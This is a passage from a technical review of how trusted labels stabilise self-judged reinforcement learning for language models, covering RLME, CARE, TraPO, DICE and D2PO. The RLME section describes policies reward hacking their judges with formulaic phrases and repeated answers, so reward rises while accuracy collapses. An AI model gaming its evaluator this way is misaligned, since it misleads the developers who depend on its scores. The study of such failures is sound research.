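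These labels came from the policy's own starting weights, yet they did less damage to this category than strict judges with different weights and training data. The labels were fixed before training, so the policy's later mistakes could not affect them. The method still needs some trusted labels to set the number of votes required. In one of six combinations of model and dataset, the policy was so overconfident that a threshold of 20 votes out of 32 was too low, and the result was 3.4 points below the result with the answer key.

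Solving before judging works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%, so the judge's answers were almost as good as an answer key. If a judge solves only 20% of problems, its false-positive rate can be as high as 80%, so solving first offers little protection. On programming problems, committing to a solution first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's inflation from 0.38 to 0.23 but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

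The judge and the policy also need to make different mistakes. If the library's judge makes the same mistake about reserved books as the policy, it will also write "yes", find that the answers match and accept the policy's wrong answer. Shared weights make shared mistakes more likely, and majority voting can collapse for the same reason.

The method also requires answers that can be compared. The judge can commit to "no" before reading a reply about renewals, but there is no single correct way to apologise to a member for a lost book. Zhou suggests that for such tasks the judge could commit to written criteria before reading the answer, but does not test this.

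## How few trusted labels keep training stable, and which ones to buy

When a judge cannot work out the right answer alone, some trusted labels have to come from outside. The developer then has to decide how many to buy and how to use them.

Suppose the librarian agrees to check 100 answers a week. The library can train the discriminator on her marks so that it ranks later answers better. It can use her marks instead of the discriminator to reward the policy on those 100 questions. Or it can keep her marks out of training and use them to audit the discriminator, by checking whether its outputs still agree with them.

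Auditing needs the fewest labels. If a judge is right about 80% of answers, 100 labels measure its accuracy with a standard error of four percentage points, and 400 labels with a standard error of two. The failures worth catching are often much larger than these errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3 policies of four sizes trained on their own verdicts. A hidden answer key for 128 questions was enough to reveal that the judges ended up accepting 79% to 95% of the answers, while only 16% to 39% were correct. An audit can only show when to stop training. A developer who keeps picking the checkpoint with the best audit score gradually fits the run to the audit labels, so some of them should stay unused until the end.

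Direct rewards have more influence on the policy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, takes part of the reward from a rule-based check that a judge's biases cannot affect. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses an answer key for labelled mathematics problems and separate scoring models for unlabelled ones. On a set of simple word problems, three of the four runs that relied on one scoring model alone collapsed, while none of the six runs that also used the answer key did.

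The labelled problems in those six runs made up less than 1% of the data but had half the weight in the loss, so a small share of labels can have a large influence. On competition problems, Shen and colleagues gave the answer key a weight of only 0.1, but adding the key still raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points on three years of a competition.

### One known answer in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, prevented most of a collapse with trusted answers to only 1% of the questions. Their method, RLME, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem. A judge read the problem, the solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability that it would reply "Yes":

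reward = log P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

Training raised the probability of solutions that scored above their group's average. In the main experiment, the judge was the policy itself with its current weights.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a run that used the answer key as its reward. Much of this gain probably came from learning the required format. In *Co-rewarding*, an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size did far worse on GSM8K than on the harder MATH500, which suggests the low starting score reflects how the model presents its answers more than how well it calculates.

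A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live judge, so sharing weights made little difference at this stage. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges, accuracy peaked and then declined, a sign that the policy was exploiting them.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training the self-judging policy long after its accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

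Using four judges did not prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities from the live policy and from frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. With this kind of average, a single firm "no" sharply lowers the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as from one judge that gives it 0.29. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, and the policy again found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

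Adding the true answer to the judge's prompt for 10% of questions kept accuracy stable in the extended run. With true answers for 1% of questions, or about 75 of the roughly 7,500 in GSM8K's training set, accuracy declined only slightly.

This is far below the threshold of one half in the single-pair derivation, probably because a stock phrase works on every question, so penalizing it on one question also discourages it on the others.

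The logarithm in the reward may also help. A phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge detects that the answer is wrong, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.2. One such question in a hundred would roughly cancel the gain on the other ninety-nine. The penalty only has an effect if some of the six solutions avoid it, because the update compares solutions within a group.

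Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that the known answers anchor what the judge counts as correct. With a live judge, both explanations could be true, because training the policy on those questions also changes the judge. Repeating the 1% run with a frozen judge would help tell them apart. The result comes from one dataset with exact numerical answers, and the slight decline could be the start of a slower collapse.

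### Training without the wrong votes

Masking the wrong labels in a majority-vote run directly tests whether they cause the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and 17,398 mathematics problems. They trained one version on true answers, another on majority votes, and a third on majority votes with zero weight given to every problem where the vote was wrong.

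With ordinary voting, accuracy rose at first and then fell quickly. The share of correct votes was already declining before accuracy fell. With the wrong votes masked, accuracy stayed stable. The same pattern appeared with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model and on a set of logic puzzles.

This is strong evidence that wrong self-made labels drive the collapse. Rewarding the most common answer cannot be the whole cause, because the masked runs did that too. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for self-play, in which a model generates its own training problems. The amount of bad data that gets past a filter determines whether self-play training collapses.

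Masking requires an answer key to identify the wrong votes, so it is useful as a diagnostic but not as a practical method. The masked runs kept only correct labels, so the stability of those runs does not show that self-generated labels are safe in general. The experiment also does not test exploitation of a judge.

### What a label is worth

A developer who can afford only part of the answer key should buy the labels that would change training most. Wang and colleagues measure this by comparing the update that the vote implies with the update that the true answer implies. Each of the policy's G answers to a problem gets a reward r of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then converts the rewards into advantages:

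A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The value of a label is the distance between the two sets of advantages, called the corrective advantage gap:

gap = √( Σ_i (A_true,i − A_vote,i)² )

In one example from the paper, the model has to work out how many games a player lost. It gave the answers 3, 4, 4, 10, 6 and 3, and two attempts contained no readable answer. The vote tied between 3 and 4 and went to 3, but the right answer was 6.

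| Answer | Times given | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Anything else, or none | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The squared differences add up to 19.5, so the gap is 4.41. Most of the gap comes from the three attempts that answered 3 or 6, because the two labels push them in opposite directions.

When the vote is wrong, the gap depends only on how many answers agree with it, m, and how many are correct, k. If k is at least 1, the definition simplifies to:

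gap² = 2G·[ 1 + √( mk / ((G − m)(G − k)) ) ]

| Eight answers to one problem | Gap |
|---|---|
| The vote is correct | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, none is correct | 2.83 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, one is correct | 4.88 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, three are correct | 5.66 |

Labels are most valuable for problems on which the policy is split between the right answer and one wrong answer. When all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, they receive equal rewards whether they are graded by the true label or by majority vote. Equal rewards produce no update, so the label has no immediate value and the vote does no immediate harm. But a developer who chooses labels by their immediate value will never buy them for the errors that the policy makes every time.

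Wang and colleagues also prove a link between the gap and the direction of training. In the simplest case, where each answer moves the weights equally far in an independent direction, the cosine of the angle between the vote's update and the true answer's update is 1 − gap²/(2G). In the example, this is −0.22, so the vote moves the policy slightly away from the true answer's direction. The guarantee is much weaker when answers overlap. If the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions (the condition number) is 10, the cosine could be as high as 0.73.

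### Predicting which labels to buy

Nobody can calculate the gap for a problem without knowing its true answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore predicts it with two small classifiers. Their inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the way its votes are split. Each training step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each problem.
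2. The first classifier estimates the chance that each vote is correct. The quarter of problems with the most reliable votes keep them as labels (a tenth for the smallest model), and the estimated chance scales down their effect on training.
3. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which gives an expected gap.
4. The developer buys true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
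5. The policy trains on the bought answers and the reliable votes, and skips all other problems.
6. Both classifiers train on the bought answers.

Each bought label both rewards the policy and trains a discriminator. These classifiers, like D2PO's discriminator, have their own weights and learn only from trusted labels. But after a short warm-up, all new labels come from problems whose votes the first classifier rates as unreliable. If it rates a wrong vote as reliable, the method does not buy the label that would reveal the mistake.

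The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers where votes were most divided, votes for the rest | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true answers with the largest actual gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
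| CARE with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying trusted labels for a random 20% of problems made almost no difference when votes supplied the rest. For each of the other selection rules, training only on the bought labels worked better than adding the unfiltered votes. Much of CARE's advantage therefore probably comes from the problems it skips. This would also explain why CARE beat the rule that used the actual gaps, because that rule kept the votes for the other 80% of problems.

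The choice of labels also mattered, because replacing the second classifier with a random choice lowered accuracy. The differences were larger on the logic puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 9.4% with votes alone, 10.5% with a random fifth of the true answers, 91.0% with CARE, and 92.7% with all the true answers.

A 20% budget is still large, at about 3,500 answers in each of the two training passes through the problems. The method is also designed to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run, which can hide a later collapse. Finding that checkpoint requires trusted labels beyond the 20%.

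### Why the choice mattered less in D2PO

In D2PO, Singhal and colleagues found that buying labels for the pairs with the closest scores worked about as well as choosing pairs at random. This conflicts less with CARE's results than it might seem, because close scores signal uncertainty, much as divided votes do, and choosing the most divided votes on the mathematics problems was not reliably better than choosing at random. D2PO did not test a rule that looks for correctable errors.

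CARE also acts earlier, replacing a vote before the policy learns from it, whereas D2PO collects trusted labels only after the policy has trained on the silver ones. In D2PO, even a perfect choice of pairs could not prevent the wrong updates that the silver labels had already caused. The trusted labels help mainly by training the discriminator, and almost any recent pair works for that.

Corrections to preference pairs also vary less in value. In the single-pair derivation, a correct label pushes the policy's margin m up with strength σ(−m), and a wrong label pushes it down with strength σ(m). The distance between the two pushes is:

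σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1

This is the same for every margin, so correcting a slight error changes the push on m as much as correcting a serious one, although pairs still differ in how strongly they move the weights. The best rule would therefore mostly select the pairs whose silver labels are most likely to be wrong. D2PO's reward models were often close to chance accuracy early in training, so their scores were probably a poor guide to which labels were wrong.

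Singhal and colleagues did not test these explanations. One could test them by training a classifier to predict wrong silver labels and using it to choose pairs in D2PO before the policy trains on them.

### Deciding which votes to trust

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the labelled problems as given and uses them to select unlabelled ones. It assumes that when the policy is really learning to solve a problem, its progress on that problem will resemble its progress on labelled problems.

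After each pass through the data, the method records how often the policy's answers to a problem match the label. For labelled problems, the label is the true answer, and for the others it is the majority vote. The policy trains only on labelled problems for the first five passes. TraPO then compares each unlabelled problem's record u with the average record v of the labelled problems:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

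The policy trains on the 10% of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity, along with any others above 0.5. Their records then join the average. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training data | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, no filter, best method | 40.0% |
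| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled problems | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled problems | 45.5% |

With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched the average that full training reached with 45,000. It did worse than full training on AIME 2024 and AMC, although the abstract says it did better on all benchmarks. The reduction in labels is also less impressive than it looks, because 4,000 labels alone already reached 43.1% and the other 41,000 added only 2.4 points.

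The gain depends on how strict the filter is. When Yang and colleagues admitted the most similar 50% instead of 10%, accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with the 1,000 labels alone. Shortening the warm-up from five passes to two also lowered accuracy, to 39.2%.

Similarity seems to track correctness, since the most similar tenth of the problems did more than 40% better than the least similar tenth. But it is unclear how the 0.5 threshold selects for correctness. Suppose the average labelled record rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 over five passes. If 90% of the policy's answers to an unlabelled problem agree on the same wrong answer in every pass, the problem's similarity is 0.96. If agreement instead falls evenly from 90% to 10%, the similarity is still 0.70. Nearly every problem should therefore pass under the published formula. Yet lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the score by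 3.2 points, so the code may calculate something stricter.

The choice of model may have helped too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting succeeded only for models specialised in mathematics, such as Qwen-Math, the family that TraPO's main experiment used. With a general 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps. TraPO kept improving, but finished only 1.1 points ahead of the best unfiltered mixture.

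### Replaying old preference pairs

For preference training, the closest equivalent is DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, which reuses old labels instead of buying new ones. In each of two rounds, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, after a length penalty, form a preference pair. These pairs make up half of each round's training data, and the other half is drawn from about 10,000 old labeled pairs. Because the policy is also the judge, the old labels train it in both roles.

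The old pairs come from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 produced, although the paper describes them as human preference data. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the comparisons behind the final win rates, so the results partly measure agreement between two versions of the same model.

Of five replay shares tested with the Zephyr model, from none to all, a share of one half worked best, with a length-controlled win rate of 20.7% after two rounds. When Zephyr trained only on the old pairs, its win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round and then fell to about 5% in the second, another collapse in which the policy trained on no self-made labels.

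The results for Zephyr's first round separate the effects of replay and the length penalty:

| | No replay | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| Length penalty | 18.9% | 19.0% |

With the length penalty in place, replay added almost nothing in this round. Any substantial benefit must have come in the second round, and the researchers saw no further improvement after the third.

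DICE's self-generated labels were fairly accurate from the start, which may explain why they helped even without replay. On 500 pairs of answers from the Zephyr policy, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data.

### Comparing the budgets

| Method | Trusted share | What the trusted labels do | Length of training |
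|---|---|---|---|
| RLME | 1% or 10% of questions | Inform the judge's verdict | Far beyond peak accuracy |
| CARE | 20% of problems | Reward the policy and train two classifiers | About 540 steps |
| TraPO | 25% of problems | Reward the policy and select votes | More than five passes |
| DICE | 50% of pairs, all old | Train the policy and judge together | 600 steps |

These shares don't show which method uses labels most efficiently. A few dozen answers nearly prevented a collapse in RLME, while thousands of randomly chosen answers barely helped in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. This may be because the errors in RLME were more alike. Its policy used the same few phrases on every question, so a label on one question could help with all of them. Wrong majority votes on competition problems may have less in common, so correcting one would do little to fix the others. GSM8K is also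 much easier than competition problems, so RLME's judge probably gave mostly correct rewards before the policy began exploiting it.

The comparison also depends on run length. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, majority voting improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions before collapsing after 500 steps. CARE's runs were only slightly longer. Ordinary voting collapsed in that time under the same settings, so CARE clearly helped. But He and colleagues kept voting stable for about 1,000 steps on nearly the same problems by tuning the settings, without buying any labels.
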